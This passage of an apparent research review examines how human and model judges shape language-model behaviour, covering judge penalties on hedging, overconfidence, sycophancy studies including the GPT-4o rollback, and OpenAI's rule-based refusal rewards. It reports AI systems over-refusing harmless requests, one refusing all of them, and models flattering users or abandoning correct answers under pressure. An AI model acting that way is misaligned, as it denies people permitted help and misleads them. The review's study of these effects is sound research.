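Many model judges penalize hedging. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that adds hedges or emphatic phrases to answers without changing their content. Judges either mark a single answer right or wrong using a reference answer, or pick the correct answer from a pair without a reference. The table shows how often each judge accepted a correct answer written by GPT-4, and how often it picked the correct answer over an incorrect one with no added phrases.

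| Judge | Accepts correct answer: plain / hedged | Picks correct answer: plain / hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% / 47.8% | 77.0% / 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% / 91.8% | 88.5% / 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% / 77.4% | 77.3% / 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% / 88.5% | 92.9% / 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 73.7% | 93.3% / 88.3% |

Every judge chose the correct answer less often when it contained a hedge, but on the task with a reference answer, the drop ranged from 47 points for Llama 3 8B to none for GPT-4 Turbo. The effect of replacing human judges with a model could therefore vary considerably depending on the model.

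The researchers also had Llama 3 70B compare answers from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time when neither model hedged, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's. Some of this drop may be reasonable, because both answers could be correct, and a direct correct answer is usually more useful than a hedged one. The same judge's 16.5-point loss in the table is better evidence of a fault, because there the unhedged answer was wrong.

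Human judges seemed unaffected by wording in the study's small comparison. Nine people marked 100 answers against references, three for each style of wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for emphatic ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. These results are not comparable with the fall from 58.6% to 22.8%, which came from the harder task of choosing between two answers without a reference.

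Overall accuracy can also hide a bias. A judge who dislikes hedges will reject more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and the effects on accuracy partly cancel. On GPT-4's answers, hedging lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy by 3.0 points when the answer was correct and raised it by 8.3 points when it was incorrect, but overall accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 89.4%. A test of human judges with 100 answers could easily miss a change of that size.

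### Reward models and the people or models behind their labels

How a reward model scores hedged answers might reveal something about the judges behind its training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on math, general knowledge and reasoning questions. They measured accuracy as how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

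Their correction needs no new preference labels. They built a probe for hedging from matching hedged and direct answers, much as Goodfire did for compliance with harmful requests, and scaled it to length 1. For each new answer, they then removed the part of the reward model's final activations h that lies along the probe p before calculating the reward:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

The last two columns show the loss of accuracy from hedging the correct answer, in percentage points, before and after this correction. A negative figure means hedging raised accuracy.

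| Reward model | Who labeled its preference data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | People for three datasets; the fourth is synthetic | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | People and models | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | People and models | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | People and models | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | Not stated by Fein and colleagues | 22.6 | 0.5 |

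The DeBERTa model that Zhou and colleagues tested learned mostly from human choices and had the smallest penalty. The comparison is too uneven to show that model labels make the bias worse, because DeBERTa is an older and weaker model. It was close to guessing on a related math test, so it had less accuracy to lose. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline, yet their penalties range from 23.1 to 30.6 points, so the base model matters too. Separating the effects of human and model labels would require reward models trained on each kind of label for the same pairs.

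The candidate answers could also matter. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) used a control dataset that was not meant to be about hedging, but its chosen answers happened to hedge more than the rejected ones. A reward model trained on it favored hedging more than the original reward model did. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging was 0.26, compared with 0.07 for the original.

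Average accuracy on a general reward-model benchmark stayed at 70.1% after the correction. The correction also made the preference for direct answers depend more on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, the Skywork Llama model originally preferred the direct version of a correct answer almost every time, whether or not it could identify it. Afterwards, it preferred the direct version 65.4% of the time when it could identify the correct answer and 33.7% when it couldn't. Fein and colleagues did not train a chat model with the corrected rewards, so the effect on a chat model's hedging is unknown.

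### Trivia, advice and disputed questions

A plain statement suits a question with one short answer. If someone asks for the capital of France, "I think it's Paris" adds needless doubt. A question about whether to change careers has no single answer, so a good reply may need to say what it depends on. A preference dataset full of easy trivia could therefore teach a model to answer plainly, even if the judges had no objection to hedges. The same judges might teach the model to qualify its answers if the dataset contained mostly requests for advice.

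Even among factual questions, a reward model's preference for hedging depends on the type of prompt. The AllenAI reward model preferred a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong answer 5.6% of the time on grade-school math and 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong options. Both tests used the same reward model and hedge but different questions and answers, so testing a judge on a single set can be misleading.

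A judge may penalize tentative wording even on advice prompts. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models scored answers to job-interview questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 1 to a candidate who, when asked how they handle feedback, said they "try to take it constructively" and see it as a chance to grow. The model's stated reason was a lack of detail, which is a fair criticism of such a short answer, so this example alone can't show that the hedge caused the low score.

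People may accept uncertainty more readily than model judges do on open questions. In the 27,734-pair comparison described earlier, people favored answers that allowed for uncertainty, while the model judges favored concrete ones. Replacing people with those models could lead to advice with fewer useful qualifications. However, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and model judges favored vague answers more than people did. Studies need to measure vagueness and hedging separately, because a vague answer can express no doubt and a precise one can include a hedge.

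On disputed questions, "hedging" can mean presenting opposing perspectives, which a model can do without expressing uncertainty about a fact. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025) used the word this way in studying questions about human rights. If a researcher counted such answers together with expressions of uncertainty, a dataset with more political prompts could appear to make a model less sure of its knowledge.

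### Retraining with calibrated rewards

Few experiments have traced the effect of these preferences on a trained chat model. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of GPT-3 and found that the pretrained and SFT versions hedged more often than they used emphatic wording, while the RLHF version did the reverse. This suggests that preference training caused the change, but that training introduced new prompts and candidate answers along with the labels. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also cites research that attributes poor calibration, a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, to instruction tuning and synthetic data, so demonstrations may contribute too.

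Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, came closest to separating the effect of the reward from that of the prompts. They attached confidence scores from 0 to 10 to answers and found that reward models gave higher rewards to answers with high confidence scores, even when the answers were rejected ones. To correct this, they made four versions of each preference pair by attaching a high and a low score to both the chosen and the rejected answer, then fine-tuned the reward model to reward high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

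They trained chat models by reinforcement learning on 20,480 prompts. In some runs, they added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They measured calibration error by grouping answers according to stated confidence:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

If a model states 90% confidence in all its answers and gets 60% right, its calibration error is 30 points. The table shows the average calibration error over six tests when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

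| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 42.6 | 39.6 |
| Ordinary prompts, ordinary reward model | 41.1 | 40.1 |
| Confidence requests, ordinary reward model | 45.9 | 41.1 |
| Confidence requests, calibrated reward model | 37.5 | 32.7 |

Adding the confidence requests worsened calibration by 4.8 points for Llama and 1.0 for Mistral. These prompts gave the reward model more opportunities to reward high stated confidence. Keeping the requests but calibrating the reward model reduced the error by about 8.4 points for both models. Changing the reward had a larger effect than adding the prompts, but neither result identifies the effect of human judges, because Leng and colleagues kept the original choices between answers. Those choices came from both human-judged datasets, such as HH-RLHF, and model-judged ones, such as UltraFeedback. The study also measured numerical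 confidence, which may not change together with phrases such as "I'm not sure". The table has one result per condition, so differences of about a point could easily come from the training seed.

Newer methods rely less on preference judgments. *LoVeC* (2025) rewards a model when the confidence it states in a long answer matches the answer's factual accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) rewards agreement between the model's stated confidence and its internal confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) fine-tunes the model, before any reinforcement learning, on confidence targets calculated from its own sampled answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that some scoring rules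 produced overconfidence and others underconfidence. A developer can therefore cause either fault by changing only the scoring rule, without switching between human and model judges.

### A run that would change only the judge

None of these experiments keeps the prompts and answers fixed, replaces human preference labels with model labels, and then measures hedging in the trained model. A suitable experiment would first test which factual questions the SFT model can answer reliably. Researchers could ask it each question 20 times, label the answer known if it is right at least 16 times and unknown if it is right at most 4 times, and set aside the rest. Advice and other open questions would form a separate group.

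For each factual question, researchers would prepare a correct and an incorrect answer, each in a hedged and an unhedged version with otherwise identical content. People and a model would judge the same pairs with the same rubric and search tools. Some pairs would differ only in the hedge, to measure how much a judge likes or dislikes hedging. Others would compare a hedged correct answer with an unhedged incorrect one, to also test whether the judge notices errors. For open questions, the hedged version would state what the advice depends on.

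The researchers would then run DPO on each set of labels, starting from the same SFT model and using five seeds per judge. They would test the trained models on new questions, divided into known and unknown in the same way, and compare hedging rates separately for each group because an overall rate can hide important differences. Suppose four fifths of the test questions are known, and the model trained on human labels hedges on 10% of known questions and 20% of unknown ones. A model trained on model labels that hedges on 5% and 40% would have the same overall rate of 12%, but its hedges would be far more informative.

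A separate set of labels from people who can see the correct answers would help explain any difference. If these labels led to more hedging on unknown questions than the ordinary human labels did, a likely cause would be that the ordinary annotators missed errors. If the trained model still hardly ever hedged, even on questions it usually gets wrong, the annotators' dislike of hedging would be a more plausible cause. Repeating the runs with mostly trivia and then mostly advice in the training set would show how much either effect depends on the prompts.

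## Sycophancy

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people like answers that agree with them, and preference training turns this taste into a habit of the model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) supplied much of the original evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well an answer matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a choice from a weighted sum:

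P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₃x₂₃)))

A statistical model used the differences between two answers on a set of features to predict which answer crowdworkers would choose. Each feature's weight measures how much it affects the choice when the other features are equal. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, although the crowdworkers also favored truthful answers.

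No model judged the same pairs, so the analysis can't show whether a model would have chosen differently. The crowdworkers who judged the answers had also written the prompts, so an answer that matched the user's beliefs matched their own. Some of their preference for such answers may have been reasonable, since users are often right.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains that it trains models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that for this update it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, adds that the new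 reward signal weakened the influence of other reward models. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and positive ratings from users in a trial persuaded OpenAI to release it.

This episode is good evidence that optimizing for users' approval can increase sycophancy, but weaker evidence about human judges in general. A user who clicks thumbs-up rates one answer in their own conversation without seeing an alternative, while a contractor compares several answers to someone else's prompt. OpenAI also adjusted the model's default personality and the balance between reward signals in the same update. Isolating the effect of users' taste would require comparing the update with a version trained on other people's ratings of the same answers.

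Users may dislike correction more than they like flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions with GPT-5.4 mini and 198 others used it for feedback on emails. Each person used one of four versions, assigned at random: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be sycophantic to different degrees. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers on a test of common misconceptions, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9%, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one.

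Training on ratings like these would discourage a model from correcting people but might not make it agree more than it already does. The study had only about 50 people per version in each task, however, so it could have missed a small preference for flattery. The accuracy-first instructions may also have changed the model's tone, and people may have objected to the tone rather than the disagreement.

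### When the user is right and when the user is wrong

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested whether human judges prefer agreement even when the user is wrong. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. Gemini 3 Flash labeled each claim as valid, invalid, contested, unsupported or one of three other types. It also scored each answer's agreeability from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The researchers calculated the gap in agreeability between chosen and rejected answers, as in the audits described earlier.

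The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer when the two answers had different scores.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | More agreeable, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

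When two answers differed in agreeability, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's visitors chose the more agreeable one equally often. HH-RLHF has a larger gap only because its answers differed in this way more often. In Community Alignment, only 30% of pairs did, perhaps because its developers had asked a model for candidates that represented different values rather than different degrees of agreement. But its annotators also chose the more agreeable answer less often in those pairs. Even if its answers had differed in agreeability as often as HH-RLHF's, the gap would have been only about 3 points.

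The researchers next divided the pairs by the validity and subject of the user's claim:

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
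| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user states a true fact. The clearest exception is in Chatbot Arena, where agreement is also preferred when the user makes an invalid moral claim. In one of the study's examples of a moral or interpersonal prompt, a tenant whose landlord ignored black mold and whose daughter fell ill plans to create several accounts and ruin the landlord's ratings. A good answer can express anger at the landlord while advising against fake reviews, but a judge who wants support may prefer an answer that goes along with the plan.

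In both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, people chose between answers to their own prompts, so neither human judgment as such nor judging answers to one's own prompts can explain the 20-point difference on these claims. HH-RLHF's paid crowdworkers had instructions to choose the more helpful and honest answer, whereas Chatbot Arena's visitors could vote for whatever they liked. The candidate answers and the specific moral questions also differed. Community Alignment's annotators had instructions to follow their own opinions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that this setting may have led the annotators to pay more attention to values than a voter on a public website would.

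The gaps for specific types of claims are also less certain than the overall ones. The researchers reported every type with more than 100 pairs. At 100 pairs, the standard error would be about 7 points, so the −2.3 gap for Community Alignment may not differ from zero. Among Community Alignment's annotators in the United States, the gap on invalid factual claims was +10.1, based on 375 pairs, so its annotators may sometimes have rewarded unjustified agreement even though the dataset's overall gap is small.

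Community Alignment contains fewer factual claims than the others and more claims about morality and the user's own character, but this does not explain why its gap is so small. Even on valid factual claims, its gap was about 10 points below the others, so the cause must lie in the annotators, their instructions, the candidate answers or finer differences between the prompts.

The gap also depended on the user's attitude. Gemini rated users as having low openness when they seemed to want validation or treated the matter as settled, and high openness when they invited criticism. The gap was 19.3 points in HH-RLHF and 21.8 in Chatbot Arena when the user made a valid claim with low openness, but 6.7 and −3.5 when the user made an invalid claim with high openness. Judges on a single website can therefore favor agreement on some prompts and slightly disfavor it on others, and the model is trained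 on whichever prompts the dataset contains.

A simpler measure is how often an answer agreed when it should have challenged the user. Chosen answers did this more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points. Human choices therefore discouraged needless objections at least as much as they encouraged unjustified agreement. A model could learn a general reluctance to disagree from these two patterns.

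These figures depend on a model's judgment of each answer, so the researchers had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro regrade many of the pairs. The gap was positive in every dataset with all three graders, and it was always smallest in Community Alignment. The order of the other two datasets depended on the grader. Claude's grades gave a gap of 7.1 points in HH-RLHF and 10.2 in Chatbot Arena, the reverse of the original ranking. Any two graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, if either was, in only 54% to 61% of pairs.

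### Rubrics that reward agreement

Using a model as the judge does not remove the pressure to agree if its rubric rewards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to one prompt:

1. Llama 3.2 3B writes eight answers.
2. A judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, scores each answer from 1 to 5 under a rubric, and the score becomes a reward r between 0 and 1.
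3. Each answer receives an advantage, (r − average reward of the eight) / (standard deviation of the eight).
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

An answer can gain only by scoring higher than other answers to the same prompt, so even a slight preference for agreement in the rubric can influence training. The 30,823 prompts came from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but the researchers did not use those datasets' human labels.

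One study compared pairs of rubrics for 20 values. For supportiveness, the emphasizing rubric rewarded answers that validate the user's views and penalized those that challenge them, while the opposing rubric rewarded honest criticism and penalized false encouragement. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% under the emphasizing rubrics and 36.93% under the opposing ones, compared with 37.89% for a model trained with a neutral rubric. Emphasizing a value added 2.0 points on average, and explicitly asking for correction removed only 1.0.

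The two largest differences between paired rubrics were 6.0 points for supportiveness and 4.7 for narrative integrity, which favored answers that accept the user's account of events. The rubrics' wording makes both differences easy to understand. For example, a rubric that penalizes questioning the user's account will also penalize many necessary corrections.

To find values likely to have this effect, the researchers started with 3,602 values and value categories from a study of real conversations with AI. Claude rated how likely each was to encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. For each of the top 200, Claude then predicted which of two answers a judge devoted to that value would prefer in 20 test scenarios. From the top 50, the researchers picked 20 that covered eight groups of similar values, mostly favoring those that appeared often in real conversations.

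Among 20 values drawn at random for comparison, emphasizing self-expression increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing realistic expectations or clinical precision reduced it. The experiment shows that a rubric can cause sycophancy without mentioning it, but doesn't measure how often ordinary rubrics do so. It used only one small model. No human judges applied the same rubrics, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been less influenced by them.

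The test conversations mattered more than the rubrics. A separate experiment, which involved no training, tested 14 existing models on the same prompts with and without a one-paragraph description of the user. The description raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Without the description, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of users who were closed to criticism and 14.0% of those who invited it. Two studies could therefore report very different rates for the same model because their test users had different attitudes.

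### Sycophancy before preference training

If human preferences were the main cause of sycophancy, most of it should appear during preference training. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues checked this in Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, a small model from the company Hugging Face. All three have public checkpoints and training recipes. The researchers used three tests:

- SycEval asks math and medical questions, then challenges the model's answers, sometimes with invented evidence. The score is how often a challenge turns a correct answer into a wrong one.
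- The opinion test describes a user with a stated view and asks the model which side it supports. A score of 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of the user's self-image, in answers to requests for advice and to statements that rest on doubtful assumptions.

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
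| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
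| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The SFT score was always at least 92% of the score after preference training. Between pretraining and the end of SFT, scores rose by 27 to 35 points on ELEPHANT but fell on SycEval, so SFT does not increase every kind of sycophancy.

The 92% figure somewhat understates the role of preference training on the opinion test, where a model with no tendency to agree would score 50%. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above that after SFT and 42.0 points above it after preference training, so SFT accounts for 83% of the final tendency to agree. Averages can also hide large changes. Some of the ELEPHANT questions come from Reddit users whom other users judged to be in the wrong. Preference training raised the share of Olmo 3's answers that emotionally validated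 these users from 74.0% to 87.6%, but lowered the share that accepted their framing from 87.7% to 70.5%.

Measured sycophancy also depends on the test. Blank and colleagues found that training on part of Olmo 3's preference data roughly tripled the rate at which a model abandoned correct answers, while Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points on SycEval after the full preference stage. The two studies used different training data, questions and objections. Results vary even within SycEval, where Tülu 3 after SFT abandoned 27.6% of its correct answers on math questions and 79.6% on medical ones. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identified five ways that earlier studies had measured sycophancy and warned that their results are hard to compare. None of the studies it reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic.

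The results are also weak evidence about human judges, because models supplied much of the preference data in these recipes. Olmo 3's preference pairs came largely from contrasting two Qwen models and from GPT-4.1's judgments. SmolLM3 used preference data derived from Tülu 3's, including pairs built from the same two Qwen models. A small effect of preference training here doesn't rule out a larger effect from training on thousands of human votes.

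### Which datasets look sycophantic

Yang and colleagues then looked for sycophancy in the training data. They took 450 opinion questions and recorded each model's internal activations when the answer agreed with the user and when it disagreed. They used the average difference between the two as a direction associated with agreement, much like Goodfire's probe. They then scored each dataset by how far its answers pointed in this direction. A score of zero was the average for all the training data they examined.

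SFT and preference examples had similar average scores. Both averaged 0.025 in SmolLM3. SFT examples averaged 0.052 and preference examples 0.066 in Olmo 3, and SFT examples averaged 0.014 and preference examples 0.001 in Tülu 3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples during SFT as during preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets.

The content of those datasets weakens this evidence. The top SmolLM3 dataset contains summaries, including one of a friendly email about scheduling meetings. The top Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 datasets contain math word problems, such as one about a farmer named Mr. Johnson who weighs his cows to check a news report. Neither example flatters a user. High-scoring examples often had cheerful words and named people, so the direction may partly reflect those features. Adding the direction to the models' activations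 made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic but hardly affected Olmo 3.

Counting examples is also a rough way to compare the stages, because in preference training a consistent difference within pairs can matter even if both answers have low scores. The chosen answers scored 0.020 to 0.025 higher than the rejected ones in all three families.

Two Tülu 3 datasets with human-written answers, No Robots and OpenAssistant, scored below average for sycophancy, at −0.012 and −0.020. But a set of model-written math answers scored −0.016, and the prompts differed between all three datasets, so these scores are only weak evidence that human writers produce less sycophantic answers.

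Human preferences may also have entered the SFT data indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that advanced models wrote much of it and had themselves been through preference training. A habit that human judges encouraged in an older model could then reach a new one through demonstrations, perhaps even when the habit isn't visible in the text. In that case, the stage comparison would make a habit that began with human judges look like a product of SFT.

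As a preliminary check, the researchers scored 1,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, which contains human-written Reddit replies ranked by users' votes. Both the preferred and the rejected replies scored well below the SFT and preference data. They caution that human writing differs in style from the models' training data, which could lower all the Reddit scores. Comparing replies within each pair avoids most of this problem. The difference was positive but tiny, with the preferred reply scoring higher in 52% to 53% of pairs. This suggests that Reddit voters only slightly prefer whatever the direction measures. The check can't show which preferences shaped the models that wrote the SFT data.

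### What neither study swapped

Both 2026 studies found that chosen answers lean toward agreement, but too weakly or unevenly to support the idea that a general human taste for flattery is the main cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found a preference in the same direction, but the 2026 studies differ from theirs on how much of a trained model's behavior that preference explains.

Neither study replaced one annotator source with another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three sets of human choices with different prompts, candidate answers and instructions, but did not train a model on any of them. Their rubric experiment did involve training, but it used the same model as the judge throughout. Yang and colleagues compared models from training stages that differed in their prompts, answers, labels and training methods, and those labels came largely from other models.

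A small preference in the labels could still have a large effect after enough training, since the difference between Bhattacharjee and colleagues' paired rubrics was still growing when the experiment ended. A relabeling experiment could begin with Chatbot Arena pairs in which the visitor makes an invalid moral claim, because visitors' preference for agreement was strongest there. A model and a group of people who had not written the prompts would judge the same answers under the same rubric. If the model and these people both favored agreement much less than the visitors did, the visitors' preference would more likely come from their stake in the conversation or their lack of instructions than from being human. Before a full training run, influence functions could help check whether these pairs affect a reward model.

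### Human and model answers to the same advice questions

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared how eight language models and people responded to requests for advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of cases, and people did so in 22%. When the Reddit community had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 42% of the time on average.

Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the benchmark's human answers and their own models' answers to the same questions. The table covers 3,027 open-ended requests for advice and 2,000 of the Reddit posts. Each range spans the three model families, and the figures for pretrained models include only coherent, relevant answers.

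| Behavior | Human answers | Pretrained models | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user, advice | 19.3% | 37–47% | 65–84% |
| Avoids direct guidance, advice | 18.7% | 37–59% | 87–90% |
| Accepts the user's framing, advice | 63.3% | 91–94% | 90–96% |
| Validates the user, Reddit posts | 6.7% | 14–20% | 56–74% |
| Avoids direct guidance, Reddit posts | 4.2% | 7–12% | 66–73% |
| Accepts the user's framing, Reddit posts | 64.6% | 89–96% | 88–93% |

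The models validated users and avoided direct guidance much more often by the end of SFT, so the demonstrations are a plausible cause. The models already accepted users' framing at a high rate after pretraining, so the writers of the demonstrations probably did not create that behavior.

Because the humans and models answered the same questions, the choice of questions can't explain the difference between their answers, but the setting might. People replying to strangers online can be blunter than a contractor writing for a polite assistant would be. The Reddit posts also favor the humans in this comparison, because the researchers selected cases where the community had already judged the poster to be at fault. And GPT-4o may detect validation more readily in a chat model's polished style than in a short human reply.

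The comparison also doesn't measure what a model would learn from the answers. Researchers could test that by fine-tuning one copy of a pretrained model on the human answers and another on a chat model's answers to the same questions, then giving both new requests for advice. A third copy, trained on answers from contractors following an assistant's style guide, would show whether any reduction in sycophancy came from having human writers or from the bluntness of online forums.

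## Refusals: how often and in what style

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained one chat model with safety judgments from human annotators and another with judgments from a model grader, using the same prompts. This comes close to replacing the human judges with a model and training on both sets of judgments, which the sycophancy studies did not do. When a user asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the human-labeled model apologized and declined to help, while the model-graded one answered the question.

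OpenAI's policy for the experiment covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It called for one of three responses:

- A hard refusal consists of a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. It suits requests such as instructions for a crime.
- A soft refusal acknowledges the user's feelings, gently encourages them to seek help, and declines to describe methods of self-harm.
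- Compliance is the right response to everything else, including requests to classify or summarize text about a harmful subject.

A model can therefore fail by refusing too often, by refusing too rarely, or by refusing in the wrong style.

### Turning a policy into a reward

The model-graded version used a method that OpenAI calls rule-based rewards. It has four steps:

1. Researchers break the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user's request".
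2. They write rules that rank combinations of propositions for each type of request. When a hard refusal is appropriate, a short apology with a clear refusal ranks highest, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and an answer with disallowed content ranks lowest.
3. A grader model reads each answer and estimates the probability that each proposition is true.
4. During reinforcement learning, the researchers add a weighted sum of these probabilities to the ordinary reward model's score.

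The total reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

R_total(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(p, c)

R_rm is the reward model's score, each φᵢ is a feature of the answer, and each wᵢ is that feature's weight. Most features are probabilities of single propositions. Five others are probabilities that the answer belongs to broader classes, such as "ideal".

Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, and the reward model scores a helpful answer 2.0 and a refusal 1.9. The grader puts the probability of "states an inability to comply" at 0.02 for the helpful answer and 0.95 for the refusal. With an illustrative weight of −3 on that proposition, the totals become 1.94 and −0.95, so the refusal now scores far below the answer.

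The researchers chose the weights by minimizing the following loss over pairs of answers in which the rules ranked one above the other:

loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. In the example, it falls from 0.9 to 0.

People still wrote the rules for the model-graded version, supplied the helpfulness preferences used to train R_rm, and labeled 518 answers that the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. Average accuracy in judging propositions was 93.6% for the largest grader and 43.8% for the smallest.

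For the human-labeled version, annotators who had worked with similar policies for months rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. They also supplied an ideal answer, either by copying one from a model or by writing their own. The researchers trained the reward model on the ratings and used the ideal answers for SFT.

### Fewer unsafe answers, more over-refusals

Members of the research team compared answers from the largest models without knowing which model had written each one. The helpful-only model was trained without safety data.

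| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Model grader | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The human-labeled model refused about five times as many harmless requests as the model-graded one. The safety column appears to cover all of the roughly 350 prompts in the test, so a score of 97.3% would mean nine or ten unsafe answers. Only 70 of those prompts called for a hard refusal. On 790 real user requests that an automatic filter had flagged as unsafe, the human-labeled model avoided unsafe content 99.8% of the time and the model-graded one 96.0%.

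The over-refusal gap depended heavily on the test prompts. On 198 XSTest questions, which sound alarming but are harmless, the human-labeled model refused 4.5% and the model-graded one 0.5%. The human evaluation added real requests that the filter had flagged but the evaluators considered harmless. The human-labeled model's overall refusal rate there was 15.3%, so it probably refused around 40% of the added requests, compared with about 9% for the model-graded one. The gap would then be about 30 points on those requests, compared with 4 on XSTest.

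### The model that refused everything

An earlier human-labeled model refused every harmless request in OpenAI's test set. Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the candidate answers. For requests that called for a hard refusal, the annotators had given refusals high ratings, as the policy required. But only a third of the harmless requests had a refusal among their four candidates that the annotators could rate poorly. With 2,679 prompts of each type, the data contained about 2,679 examples in which a refusal was right and 890 in which it was wrong.

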